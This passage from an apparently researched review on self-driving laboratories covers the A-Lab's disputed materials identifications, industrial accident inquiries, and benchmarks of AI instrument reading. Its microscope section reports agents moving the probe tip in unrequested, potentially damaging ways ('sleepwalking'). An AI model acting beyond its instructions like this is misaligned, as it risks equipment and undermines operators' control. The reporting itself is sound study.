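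The second program performed the Rietveld refinement and reported the amount of each phase. Szymanski and colleagues write in the supplement that they trained it on eight patterns, all from samples of one compound, Li₂MnO₃, and rewarded it for reducing Rwp in few steps. They tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds, and it recovered roughly the right proportions. This was a narrow base for a program that then had to analyze targets spanning 33 elements, since many of those targets had large, irregular unit cells. Its reward also depended on Rwp, which cannot distinguish a poor peak shape from a missing phase.

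The original paper reported a success rate of 71 per cent, or 41 of 58 targets. People then reground and reheated some of the failed products by hand and obtained two more targets, including Mg₃NiO₄. According to Leeman and colleagues, the resulting total of 43 included seven that the A-Lab team classed as partial successes because the target made up less than half of the sample.

### The re-analysis

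Leeman and colleagues examined all 43 products but counted errors in only 36 of them. They found at least one error in 35 of those 36, and often more than one.

| Error | Compounds affected (of 36) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The fit is so poor that it supports no conclusion | 18 | Ba₂ZrSnO₆ |
| The structure fitted is not the one predicted | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄ |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered, and a disordered form is known | 24 | MgTi₂NiO₆ |
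| The compound was already in the literature | 3 | MnAgO₂ |

The poor fits left obvious peaks unexplained. For Ba₂ZrSnO₆, Leeman and colleagues could account for all the clear peaks with four known phases. Two were unreacted ingredients, tin oxide and zirconium oxide. The others were BaSnO₃, at 44 per cent of the weight, and BaSn₀.₅Zr₀.₅O₃, at 21 per cent. BaSn₀.₅Zr₀.₅O₃ has the target's composition, but its tin and zirconium are disordered. Even if this disordered form counts as the target, the yield in this fit is well below the A-Lab's threshold. The leftover ingredients also suggest that the reaction was incomplete.

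Mg₃NiO₄ shows how changing the structure used in a fit can hide a failed prediction. The predicted structure is ordered and should produce a peak at 21.1°, but the measured pattern has none there. The team fitted the pattern with a structure in which magnesium and nickel share sites at random. This fits fairly well, but it describes a mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide in a single crystal, which chemists have studied for many years. The size of the unit cell supports that reading. In such mixtures the cell is a cube whose edge shrinks in proportion to the nickel content, from 4.214 ångströms for pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 for pure nickel oxide. The edge here is 4.203 ångströms, which implies (4.214 − 4.203) ÷ (4.214 − 4.172), or about 26 per cent nickel, close to the 25 per cent in the recipe.

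The software is not solely to blame in this case. The A-Lab's list of learned reactions includes magnesium oxide and nickel oxide combining to form MgNiO₂, a known disordered compound of the same type. After the automated attempts failed, people made the sample that the paper counted as Mg₃NiO₄.

The most common error was mistaking a disordered compound for an ordered one, and the X-ray pattern often could not have distinguished the two. The ordered and disordered forms of MgTi₂NiO₆ have peaks at the same angles, with only slightly different heights. Leeman and colleagues fitted the pattern adequately with the known disordered form and 2 per cent nickel oxide. They accept that very careful measurement might still reveal the ordered form, but argue that a known compound is the better explanation until there is such evidence. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the main sign of ordering would be a peak at 9.3°,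 but the scan began at 10°.

The conclusion that nothing was new is a little harsh in the case of CaFe₂P₂O₉, the only one of the 36 compounds in which Leeman and colleagues found none of the four errors. They don't count it as a discovery because mineralogists described a natural form in 2023, but the mineralogists' paper appeared after the A-Lab team had submitted its own.

The re-analysis is also limited, because Leeman and colleagues worked from digitised images of the published plots, without the instrument settings, and did not refit every pattern. They do not claim that their fits are definitive. Their work is strong evidence that the published patterns did not establish the claimed structures, but weaker evidence about what each powder contained. Determining that would take new measurements or a fresh sample. They cite one such attempt, in which another group prepared Ba₆Na₂Ta₂V₂O₁₇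 and found that its atoms were stacked differently from the prediction.

### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the syntheses. Chemistry World (2024) quotes him as writing, "We have no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement". He said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve, not what a person could do with its data afterwards. This is a fair defence of the software as a first attempt, but it does not support the claim about new materials, which depended on correct identifications.

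In an *Author Correction* published in *Nature* on 19 January 2026, Szymanski and colleagues say that by "novel" they meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They also refitted the patterns by hand, and reviewers assessed the new fits.

| | Original, 2023 | Corrected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Made | 41 | 36 |
| Inconclusive | none | 4 |
| Not obtained | 17 | 17 |
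| Success rate | 71% | 63% |
| Recipes that gave the target | 37% of 355 | 30% of 353 |

The team removed one target, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been in the training data by mistake. The 36 compounds in the corrected count are not the same 36 that Leeman and colleagues scored for errors. Their set included the two made with human help and left out the seven partial successes.

The correction supports the criticism that the targets were less novel than first claimed. The original paper said that, to the team's knowledge, 52 of the 58 targets had no earlier synthesis report. The corrected supplement lists an earlier report of the same or a closely related composition for 44 of the 57. The laboratory had originally reported making 38 of those 44 targets, counting the two finished by hand, but only four of the 13 with no earlier report. The A-Lab seems to have done much better where chemists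 had already made something similar, although with 13 cases the gap is uncertain.

Szymanski and colleagues count a compound as a success whether it forms with an ordered or a disordered structure. They explain in the corrected paper that standard calculations cannot represent a site shared by two elements, so the database lists ordered structures even for compounds that may form with some disorder. Their rule is reasonable for checking whether a recipe gives a certain composition and basic structure, but it does not test the predicted arrangement of atoms. Leeman and colleagues reject treating the two forms as the same material because disorder can change properties such as magnetism and conductivity. This difference in definition explains much of the gap between "36 made" and "none new".

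The manual refits address the complaint about poor fits more directly. For each of the 36, the team reports that a satisfactory fit is possible only if the target is included. The critics had asked for this comparison with known phases, but a known disordered form of the target now counts as the target rather than as a competing phase. The refits also test only whether the target is present, a weaker standard than the original threshold of half the sample. Szymanski and colleagues acknowledge that many samples contain prominent by-products but maintain that the software generally identified the main phase correctly.

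Even by the team's own standard, the patterns could not support four of the 40 successes the software had claimed. The laboratory's first report could not have revealed this, because the same software produced both the identifications and the success rate. An outside re-analysis could, because the team had published its patterns and structure files. It could also show that the same assumption about order affected two-thirds of the compounds, which is hard to see when each target is judged separately.

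### What a confidence figure leaves out

The A-Lab's network already attached a confidence to each answer, so a lack of any uncertainty estimate does not explain the errors. The confidence was the share of votes an answer received from 100 versions of the network, all trained on the same simulated patterns. If those patterns did not include the true compound, the versions could still vote for the same closest wrong match. A high share of votes shows that the answer is stable within the list of candidates, but not that the list is complete.

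A more useful measure would compare the best fit that includes the target with the best fit from known phases alone, showing how much the target improves the match. If the two fits are about equally good, the software should report the result as inconclusive. The A-Lab team applied much the same test by hand for the correction. For claims about order, the software would also have to test the disordered form as an alternative and look specifically at the peaks where the ordered and disordered forms differ.

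Automating this is hard because a large unit cell with many adjustable positions can fit almost any pattern. Leeman and colleagues mention several programs that interpret powder patterns automatically, including one that recognises crystal forms of organic compounds in a robotic laboratory, but say that each attempts something far more modest than unsupervised refinement of unknown compounds. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University who was not involved in either paper, told Chemistry World that until software can handle shared sites, a knowledgeable person needs to check what a laboratory has made.

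More kinds of data would also help. Leeman and colleagues recommend measuring the composition of new materials as well as their structure, though in a mixture a composition measurement gives only an average. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the A-Lab is installing a furnace system that will track reactions as they happen. The system could show which compounds form along the way, but it would not by itself distinguish tin from antimony.

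### Whether the run should have paused

When a robot arm dropped an object or the computer could not fetch data from the diffractometer, the A-Lab stopped the affected task until a person stepped in, while the other stations carried on. Szymanski and colleagues report such faults at an average rate of 3.9 per cent over 2,455 samples. A doubtful identification did not stop the work in this way. According to the supplement, the planning program continues even when it cannot fully characterise a product, though less efficiently.

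That may understate the harm of a wrong identification. A false success in the A-Lab ended the search for that target, whereas a false zero in an optimisation campaign sends the search elsewhere. The error could also affect other targets, because the program stored the reactions it inferred and used them in later experiments. The 88 stored reactions include ones that produce Ba₂ZrSnO₆ and KMn₃O₆, two identifications that Leeman and colleagues dispute.

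Some of the warning signs were available at the time. Unexplained peaks were visible as soon as the software had fitted a pattern. Missing ordering peaks were nearly as easy to check, since the laboratory could have calculated their expected positions before mixing the powders. The ordered form of Zn₃Ni₄(SbO₆)₂, for example, should have a strong peak at 17.9°, and the measured pattern lacks it. For the tin and antimony compound, nothing in the scan could have indicated a problem, but comparing the two calculated patterns would have shown in advance that the scan could not distinguish between them.

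Halting the robots over every unexplained peak would have been a mistake. One recipe for CaFe₂P₂O₉, the least disputed compound in the set, produced peaks that matched no known phase in either database. The planning program treated this as a new reaction path and continued at higher temperatures, and at 1,000 °C the yield reached 75 per cent.

It would have been better to keep the furnaces running but withhold the word "success". Repeating the scans would not have helped, because the patterns were mostly sound and the error was in how they were interpreted. The products were powders chosen to be stable in air, so most samples could have waited for a chemist with little harm. If the software had referred only the reported successes with very poor fits, the chemist would have had about 18 patterns to check in 17 days, or roughly one a day.

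## What official inquiries found when warning signals were missed

The A-Lab's mistaken identifications led to a journal correction and hurt nobody. But laboratories also measure temperatures, pressures and liquid levels, and misreading one of those can start a fire.

There is very little public record of such accidents in self-driving laboratories, and no authority appears to have published an inquiry into an injury, fire or spill in one. *Safe-SDL* (Zhang, Que and colleagues, 2026) describes the safety challenges of these laboratories as unprecedented, and the perspective article *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* calls for safeguards against "potential accidents that range from near-misses to catastrophic failures". Most known mishaps come from researchers' accounts of their own work, such as one at Argonne in which a misaligned robot lifted a microplate.

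This lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because the duty to report usually depends on whether someone is hurt. The University of Illinois tells staff to report deaths, in-patient hospitalisations, amputations and the loss of an eye immediately, so that it can notify the state's workplace safety regulator. A fire started by a robot in an empty room would meet none of these conditions. Rules elsewhere may require more.

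Near misses and losses of material are even easier to overlook. In *The price of a lab accident*, Buntz (2026) reports that a research group at Texas Tech University had two near misses before an explosion maimed a student in 2010, and that the university formally documented neither. At the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, a system that refilled freezers with liquid nitrogen failed over Christmas 2023. Nobody noticed for five days, and the institute lost about 47,100 samples.

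The best available evidence therefore comes from inquiries into comparable failures elsewhere. People, not AI agents, made the decisions in all four cases below, and only one case happened in a research laboratory. But the investigators could examine instruments and logs and question witnesses, which gave them far more detail than most papers on self-driving laboratories provide.

### A threshold that turned positives into negatives

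In autumn 2021, the private company Immensa tested swabs for COVID-19 in Wolverhampton, England, under a government contract. It used the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which detects the virus's genetic material. A threshold set on the equipment determined how much virus counted as a positive result. According to the UK government's *Final report of the Serious Untoward Incident investigation*, Immensa's staff had set this threshold incorrectly, so even a machine that worked properly would have given wrong results.

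Between 2 September and 12 October, the laboratory ran 417,000 tests and reported 9,000 positives, or 2.2 per cent. Officials later calculated that about 52,000, or 12.5 per cent, should have been positive, given the mix of people tested. They first estimated that about 43,000 positives had been missed, then revised the estimate to about 39,000.

The first signal came from people who tested positive on a rapid test at home or work and then negative by PCR. PCR was the confirmatory test, so one case looked like a false positive from the rapid test. A cluster of such cases, increasingly from the South West of England, suggested that the PCR results were wrong.

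NHS Test and Trace, the government body that ran the testing programme, declared a formal incident on 22 September. Several of its teams looked into the reports, but the laboratory kept testing for another 20 days. At its average rate of error, it would have issued about 19,000 more false negatives in that time. The investigating panel found no sign that anyone had deliberately ignored the concerns, but it concluded that information already available would have exposed the wrong thresholds sooner.

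Comparing the results with the expected rate of positives would have caught the error. The laboratory ran about 10,000 tests a day, so at 12.5 per cent it should have reported about 1,250 positives a day. It reported about 220. The standard deviation from chance alone is √(10,000 × 0.125 × 0.875), or about 33. Infection rates also vary between regions and groups, so a practical check would compare laboratories that receive similar samples and leave a wide margin. Even an alarm set at half the expected rate would probably have gone off on the first full day. NHS Test and Trace did monitor its laboratories daily, but mainly to decide where to send samples.

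An ordinary, strongly positive control sample might not have revealed the problem, because the laboratory still reported 9,000 positives, presumably from swabs with a lot of virus. Detecting the problem would have required a control with only slightly more virus than the correct threshold.

Pausing Immensa's laboratory early would have done little harm by comparison, because it accounted for under 2 per cent of the national network's peak capacity of more than 580,000 PCR tests a day. UKHSA, the health agency that absorbed NHS Test and Trace, has since changed its systems to detect similar errors earlier (UKHSA, 2022). The panel examined the government's oversight and not Immensa's own conduct, so its findings do not explain why staff chose the wrong setting. The panel also declined to conclude that fixing any single weakness in that oversight would have prevented the mistake.

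### A level reading that fell while the tower filled

The clearest case of a misleading instrument comes from BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas. On 23 March 2005, workers there restarted a 170-foot (52-metre) tower that separates light hydrocarbons from heavy ones. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) found that the workers pumped flammable liquid into the tower for over three hours without removing any. The tower overflowed, and the resulting explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180.

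The tower's level instrument covered only a five-foot span near the bottom. It worked by weighing a solid body hanging in the liquid. As the level rises, the liquid supports more of the body's weight, and the instrument converts this change into a level. Once the liquid covers the body, a further rise has no effect, and the reading depends only on the liquid's density:

reading ≈ 100% × (density of the liquid ÷ density at which the covered instrument reads 100%)

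In the CSB's tests, the instrument, when covered by liquid, read 100 per cent at a density of 0.705 relative to water. The liquid at the base of the tower had reached about 300°F (149°C), where its density was about 0.55. At that density the expected reading is 0.55 ÷ 0.705, or 78 per cent, which matches the reading shortly before the overflow. Heating the liquid had lowered the reading while the true level climbed.

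| Time | Instrument reading | Level implied by the reading | Actual level, calculated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 am | 93% | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 am | 88% | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 pm | 80% | 8.0 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 pm | 78% | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

The operator at the control board believed the reading because the level normally dropped as the tower warmed up. The instrument was calibrated for a denser liquid, and its data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower was part of a different process. Operators had reported before the restart that the instrument needed repair, but supervisors decided there was too little time to fix it.

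BP had a separate high-level alarm, but it was defective and never sounded. The glass for viewing the liquid had been too dirty to use for years. Another alarm, which depended on the faulty instrument, had been on since 3:09 am. It was set at 72 per cent, and operators routinely filled the tower above that point to avoid losing flow to the furnace, so an active alarm looked normal.

Comparing the flows in and out would have exposed the error without any new equipment. At 10:10 am the control system recorded 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving. The outflow figure was wrong, because the outlet valve was shut, but the two figures still implied that the tower was gaining about 660 barrels an hour, which is hard to reconcile with a falling level reading. The operator's screen displayed the flow out but not the flow in. A simple program with access to both could have flagged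 the discrepancy within minutes.

An interlock could also have worked, even with the bad calibration. The reading never fell below 72 per cent, so a rule that blocked the feed above that level would have stopped the filling. But given how operators ran the tower, it would also have stopped most ordinary startups, so they would have had good reason to bypass it. BP would first have needed to set a safe working level.

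By the time the operators acted, removing liquid made matters worse for a while. Hot, heavy liquid began to flow out at 12:59 pm and passed through a heat exchanger, where it warmed the incoming feed, which nobody shut off. The contents of the tower expanded and spilled over the top at 1:14 pm, although the total amount inside had begun to fall. The CSB's March 2025 review, *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, reports that the American Petroleum Institute later revised its guide to pressure relief in response to the board's advice on overfilling.

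### Unexplained heat in three of the first ten batches

T2 Laboratories was a small chemical manufacturer in Jacksonville, Florida. In January 2004 it began making a petrol additive in a 2,450-gallon (about 9,300-litre) reactor. The first step used molten sodium and gave off heat. According to the CSB's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), batches 1, 5 and 10 produced more heat than the company expected, or produced it at an unexpected stage. In batch 5, the reaction ran out of control.

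The owners treated the heat as something for operators to manage. They added cooling to the first step, but they also changed the recipe in each of the first ten batches, so they could not isolate the cause. After batch 11, one owner told investors that the startup had succeeded. The company increased the batch size by a third in 2005.

On 19 December 2007, during batch 175, the operator reported a cooling problem and sent for the owners. Ten minutes later the reactor burst, and the explosion killed four people and injured 32. The CSB concluded that a loss of cooling was the only credible cause, though it could not identify the part that failed. The cooling system had no backup, and T2 ran its components until they broke.

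The company's earlier laboratory work had not revealed the danger. One of the owners had made about 110 trial batches in a one-litre glass reactor, none of which exceeded 380°F (193°C). The CSB's tests showed that a second, much more violent reaction, between the sodium and the solvent, began above 390°F (199°C).

A small vessel also loses heat more easily. In reactors of the same shape, wall area per litre is inversely proportional to the cube root of the volume. The cube root of 9,300 is about 21, so each litre in T2's 9,300-litre reactor had roughly one twenty-first as much wall to cool it as the one-litre reactor, which had needed no cooling. Many self-driving laboratories work with even smaller volumes, where the same chemistry may cause only a slight rise in temperature. Software might reasonably continue the campaign after such a rise, but it should pass the record to anyone who plans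 to scale up the recipe.

T2 needed a rule that unexplained heat stops production until someone finds the cause. Repeating the recipe in a small test cell at higher temperatures would have revealed the second reaction. A design consultant had advised a formal hazard study. The CSB thought this study would probably have led to such tests, but it found no evidence that T2 carried one out.

The work should have stopped after batch 1 or batch 5. By 1:23 pm on the day of the explosion, a pause would no longer have helped. The heater was probably already off, as the procedure required, and the reaction was supplying its own heat. In the CSB's tests, the second reaction raised the temperature by about 1,300°C a minute, far too fast for a person or an agent to respond. Chemists have mathematical criteria for recognising a runaway earlier, but acting on them still requires working cooling. A safety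 disk set to burst at 75 pounds per square inch instead of 400 would probably have released the pressure during the first reaction, without anyone having to make a decision.

### A cracking sound the day before an explosion

On 16 March 2016, a tank of hydrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide exploded at the University of Hawaii at Manoa, and a postdoctoral researcher lost an arm. She had been using the gases to grow bacteria that make bioplastics. The university commissioned an outside investigation by the UC Center for Laboratory Safety, which produced the *Report to the University of Hawaii at Manoa on the Hydrogen/Oxygen Explosion* (2016).

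In her notes for an October 2015 meeting with the head of the laboratory, the researcher herself had cited papers that advised keeping oxygen below 4.0 to 6.9 per cent to avoid an explosion, and asked whether this mattered for their work. The investigators found no answer to her question. The team later decided to premix all three gases in a 50-litre steel tank, although an earlier plan had kept the oxygen in a separate line. The mixtures they measured contained about 20 to 38 per cent oxygen.

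They considered the tank safe because its pressure stayed below the rated limit of 140 pounds per square inch. The pressure readings may well have been correct, but they could not show whether the gas would ignite. The manufacturer's instructions also said the tank was for dry air only. Safety inspectors did not question the tank in January 2016 because they used a standard checklist that covered matters such as chemical storage and training.

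Two physical warnings followed. In the weeks before the accident, the researcher told the head of the laboratory that she had received electric shocks when touching the equipment. On 15 March, she pressed the power button of a digital pressure gauge on a smaller vessel containing the same gases and heard a crack inside, and the pressure dropped at once. When she opened the vessel, she noticed a burning smell and found the culture dishes cracked and singed.

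The head of the laboratory strongly advised her not to use the small vessel again. This stop was too narrow because it left out the large tank, which had the same model of gauge. The next day she filled the tank for the eleventh time, to about 117 pounds per square inch, and pressed the button on its gauge. The tank held roughly 30 to 40 times as much gas as the small vessel would have held at its usual pressure.

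The investigators concluded that static electricity had most likely passed from the researcher through the gauge and ignited the gas mixture. They could not get the electronics of an identical gauge to produce a stray current, so pressing the button may have mattered only because it meant touching the metal. Replacing the gauge might not have prevented the ignition. The investigators stressed that many other things can ignite such a mixture and that nobody should store it.

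A rule that work stops after an unexplained event would have prevented the explosion only if it applied to every container of the gas mixture, whatever its gauge, because they all shared the possible cause. The laboratory's experiments with the tank mostly lasted three to five days, so it would have lost at most a few days' work by pausing. After the accident, the investigators found the small vessel back in an incubator, pressurised and full of bacterial cultures.

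### The runs that nobody investigates

Stopping looks like the obvious choice in hindsight in all four cases, partly because inquiries are a biased sample. Investigators start from a disaster and work backwards, so every warning they find was followed by harm. They do not examine the plants where an unexpected temperature rise was harmless and the operators were right to continue.

Even in these cases, continuing after a warning usually did not lead to an accident. T2 made 164 more batches between the third unexpected release of heat and the batch that exploded. The fire destroyed the later batch records, so nobody knows how many of those batches also ran hot. At Texas City, the CSB found that most of the 19 startups it examined from the previous five years had departed from the written procedure. The Hawaii tank had survived ten fillings. This experience probably made the people involved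 more confident, but it did little to show that the danger was small.

The available totals do not give a rate either. The CSB counted 167 serious accidents involving chemical reactions in the United States between 1980 and mid-2001, but it had no count of unexpected reactions that ended safely. The British testing network had carried out almost 150 million PCR tests, and Immensa was the only serious incident of its kind that the panel knew of in community testing. A rule strict enough to catch every such error might stop many sound laboratories, and there is no way to estimate how many from the inquiry.

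Human factors also limit the comparison with agents. Operators at Texas City were probably tired after working 12-hour shifts for 29 or more consecutive days, and the night crew left the day crew a single vague line in the logbook. An agent would not tire and could keep a complete record between shifts, but it would still have received the same false level reading.

The warning in Hawaii was obvious to a person in the room, as were the bleached wells at Argonne. Software with only a pressure gauge would have recorded a sudden drop, which looks much like a leak.

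## Tests of how well AI models read instruments and use the results

A laboratory can give an agent more information than a pressure gauge provides, for instance by adding cameras and giving it access to the raw instrument files. How much this helps depends on whether the model can read a dial or display, interpret a spectrum or image, and change its plan when the results warrant it. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately, and a good score on one is weak evidence that a model has the others.

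### Reading a dial or display

Most instruments in a self-driving laboratory send their numbers straight to a computer. Reading by camera matters for older equipment and for things like the liquid level in a measuring cylinder.

In October 2025, the FlagEval Team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published MeasureBench, the largest test of how well AI models read instruments, in *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* It has 2,442 questions about images of measuring instruments. Of these, 1,272 use photographs of 26 kinds of instrument, and the rest use computer-generated images. For each photograph, people recorded a range of acceptable answers. On one pressure gauge, for example, any reading from 62 to 66 pounds per square inch counted as correct.

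Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 18 models, read 30.2 per cent of the real photographs correctly, compared with 19.8 per cent for GPT-5 and 14.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1. Accuracy varied widely with the type of display.

| Display | Example | Photographs | Correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | Pulse oximeter | 96 | 80.2% |
| Dial | Pressure gauge | 711 | 31.5% |
| Linear scale | Measuring cylinder | 361 | 21.9% |
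| Mixed | Water meter with digits and pointers | 104 | 3.8% |

The same model gave the right unit for 96 per cent of the photographs, so it could usually identify the kind of quantity being measured. Its difficulty was in locating the pointer among the tick marks. Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference and sometimes lowered the score.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered "10:10" for 73 per cent of the real clock photographs, apparently because clocks in pictures often show that time. This kind of error is especially worrying in a laboratory, because a model that misread a pressure gauge towards its usual value would hide the anomaly the camera was there to catch. The overall score can't show how common such errors are, because a reading one tick off counts the same as one wrong by a factor of ten.

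In *Lost in Motion*, Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro, on video instead of photographs. They filmed a circular gauge, a linear gauge and a Vernier scale moving at different speeds. The models had limited success following the needle and interpreting the scale, and Fu and colleagues judged them too unreliable for safety-critical monitoring.

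Both tests predate the strongest models of late 2026, so their scores are out of date. The FlagEval Team also found that training a model on synthetic gauge pictures improved its readings substantially, though less on real photographs than on synthetic ones. A laboratory that needs camera readings would do better to test its model on its own gauges than to rely on a published score.

### Interpreting spectra and laboratory images

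A spectrum or a photograph of a bench needs more interpretation than a dial, because the model must decide which features matter. *Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research* (2024) introduced MaCBench, an early benchmark that covers extracting data from documents, understanding experiments and interpreting results. The leading models of the time were nearly perfect at identifying equipment but much worse at judging the relative positions of objects, combining text with images, and drawing conclusions that took several steps. A model with these weaknesses might reliably recognise a vial holder but fail to see that the vial is not seated in it.

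Later tests come closer to laboratory work. In *LabOPBench* (2026), models make open-ended judgments from images and a description of the experiment, and their answers are graded against expert-written rubrics. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) let agents choose which measurements to order. In one of their eight sets of tasks, the agent had to work out an unknown molecule's structure from its spectra, and each analytical technique had a cost.

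One study tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B on a spectroscopy task. On the broadest version, even the best combination of model and software scored below 60 per cent. When the task was repeated, the chance that every attempt succeeded fell below 5 per cent within four to six attempts. For comparison, an agent with an independent 55 per cent chance of success each time would succeed five times in a row with probability 0.55⁵, or about 5 per cent. An unattended campaign may need dozens of correct interpretations in a row.

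Working out an unknown structure is harder than most tasks in a routine campaign. For example, the agent that checked a zero yield against its raw spectrum already had the expected position of the product's peak. The low scores therefore apply mainly to laboratories that look for new substances, as the A-Lab did, and less to those that track a known substance.

### An agent at a real microscope

Most benchmarks run entirely on a computer. In *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) connected AI agents to an atomic force microscope, which scans a fine tip on a small flexible arm across a surface and records how the arm bends. Their system, AILA, uses one agent to control the microscope and another to analyse the data. Their benchmark, AFMBench, has 100 tasks that the agents had to carry out on the microscope.

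The four language models tested were old by the end of 2026. Their error rates ranged from 29 per cent for GPT-4o to 67 per cent for GPT-3.5. GPT-4o completed 88 per cent of the tasks that needed only the microscope's documentation, but 33 per cent of those that needed only image analysis. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had done well on written questions about materials science but failed about half the tasks, often because it passed them to the wrong agent. A laboratory should therefore be wary of choosing a model based on its scores on written questions.

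Some agents also did things nobody had asked for. In one case, GPT-4o was told only to change the cantilever, the arm that carries the tip, but it also moved the tip in ways that could have caused damage. In another, it was told to capture an image and calculate friction, but it performed extra actions as well. Mandal and colleagues call this behaviour "sleepwalking" and observed it in another model too. They do not report how often it led to risky movements, so the cases show only that such movements can happen.

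As a safeguard, the team removed the documentation for delicate operations, such as laser alignment and factory calibration, from the material the agent could consult. They also barred it from installing software, and when someone told it to install some, it failed, as intended. But the agent was still allowed to control the tip, so removing the documentation would not have prevented the unrequested tip movements. An interlock that blocked tip movement during a cantilever change would have been a more direct safeguard. The team decided against having a person approve risky actions because waiting for approval would slow the work.

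The same study includes a good example of checking an instrument against itself. The microscope scans each line forwards and backwards, and the two profiles should match if its feedback settings are right. AILA used their similarity as a score while it searched for better settings. On a calibration grid, the score was between 0.39 and 0.77 in the first round and above 0.81 after 15 rounds of three images each. An agent could also use this comparison to detect unreliable scans, but it would miss errors that affect both directions equally, such as a wrong height calibration.

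### What happens when the results are shuffled

Reading an instrument correctly is of little use if the agent then ignores the result. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested for this by giving an agent false results and checking whether it did any worse.

The agent had to find genes that affect a particular cell behaviour when switched off. A gene with a strong enough effect counted as a hit. The agent chose 128 genes in each of five rounds, 640 in all, from more than 18,000. After each round, the program looked up the results in a table of earlier laboratory measurements and added them to the agent's prompt.

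In the shuffled version, each gene the agent had tested was given another gene's outcome. The list of outcomes still looked realistic but no longer showed which genes mattered. An agent that learned from its results would tend to choose genes related to false hits and should find fewer real hits.

| Dataset | Expected from random choice | Hits with real results | Hits with shuffled results |
|---|---|---|---|
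| IL2 | 23 | 59.4 | 57.6 |
| IFNG | 33 | 78.8 | 79.4 |
| Carnevale | 34 | 43.8 | 42.0 |
| Sanchez | 33 | 31.6 | 33.8 |
| Sanchez Down | 33 | 51.8 | 57.6 |

These figures are averages over five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The random-choice column is a rough calculation that assumes exactly 18,000 genes. For IL2, which has 654 true hits, the calculation is 640 × 654 ÷ 18,000, or about 23.

Across the five datasets, the agent found 265 hits with real results and 270 with shuffled ones. It did better than chance on most of the datasets, but that advantage must have come from the model's prior knowledge of genes. Two smaller open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B, showed the same pattern.

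Gupta and colleagues tested another possible explanation, that the results were too uninformative to use, by giving the same results to two standard statistical methods along with the language model's internal representation of each gene. With Llama's representations, at least one of the two methods beat the Llama agent on four of the five datasets. On IL2, a Gaussian process found 148 hits and the agent found 39, so the results for that dataset evidently contained useful information. But the comparison slightly favors the statistical methods because it takes the better of the two after the fact, and on IFNG the Gaussian process found only 23 hits while the agent found 44.

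Faulty readings would not mislead an agent like this, but only because it would not be guided by any readings. It would also be hard to identify from its success rate. *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?* found that combining a language model with Bayesian optimisation worked better than Bayesian optimisation alone, particularly early in the search. But prior knowledge would also produce an early lead, even if the model made no use of the readings.

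The shuffled test is now dated. Its agents had no data-analysis tools and only five rounds to learn. The dye robot provides evidence against the test's conclusion, because Claude Opus 5 saw only unnamed inputs and outputs and could hardly have matched the target colours from memory. Repeating the shuffled test with a similar model would be useful and cheap, and would not require access to the model's internal workings.

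### Chemists and a language model with the same data

The Liverpool catalysis experiment, in which a saturated detector went unnoticed for many batches, also provides evidence that a newer model changes its plans in response to results. Yeow and colleagues restarted GPT-5.1 twenty times at the beginning of the campaign and twenty times after 23 batches of results. Each restart produced 16 proposed mixtures. At the beginning, 2 of the 320 proposals combined one catalyst with ascorbic acid, platinum and the detergent SDS. After 23 batches, 194 of 320 did, including at least one from every restart.

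The restarts show that something in the accumulated record changed the model's choices. They don't show that the model used each reading well, because the record also contained new instructions from the team and there was no control with shuffled results.

From batch 24 onwards, the chemists and the model worked separately, using the same data, and each had 160 experiments in the main comparison. The team then measured each of the best mixtures 15 times.

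| Search | Hydrogen produced (micromoles per hour) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Chemists | 126 | 8 |
| Model, first run | 117 | 17 |
| Model, later run with human monitoring | 103 | 15 |

The chemists' lead of 9 over the model's first run has a standard error of √(8²/15 + 17²/15), or about 5, so it could be partly luck. Their lead of 23 over the later run is more than five standard errors. But each search happened only once, so the results don't show how much a second team or another run would differ. The chemists spent about 35 person-hours reviewing data and planning experiments.

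The model made its most basic mistake before the first batch, and it produced no error message. The platinum came as a solution of chloroplatinic acid. Platinum makes up only about 40 per cent of that compound's mass, but the model treated all of the mass as platinum. The mixtures therefore contained less platinum than it calculated, yet every dispensing log and hydrogen reading was consistent with a correctly executed experiment.

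The chemists found this error by reading the model's calculations. The model often made the same mistake in the restarts where it attempted the calculation. The error may have worsened the model's results. The chemists raised the amount of platinum in steps, and their best mixtures used 1.5 to 2 millilitres of the solution, while the model's best under the short illumination had used 1.25. But nobody ran the campaign with the calculation corrected, so the error's effect on the outcome is unknown.

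The people monitoring the later run caught crashed analyses, but restarting a batch would not correct a wrong assumption about chemistry. To find such errors, a laboratory needs someone to check the agent's calculations before the first batch, when correcting them takes almost no work.

### When the evidence contradicts the agent

Ríos-García and colleagues tried to measure how agents treat evidence by examining the steps the agents took. Their study included more than 25,000 runs, some on an atomic force microscope. A language model labelled each step in a sample of runs, for example as forming a hypothesis, testing it or updating a belief. According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, this sample contained 619 tasks.

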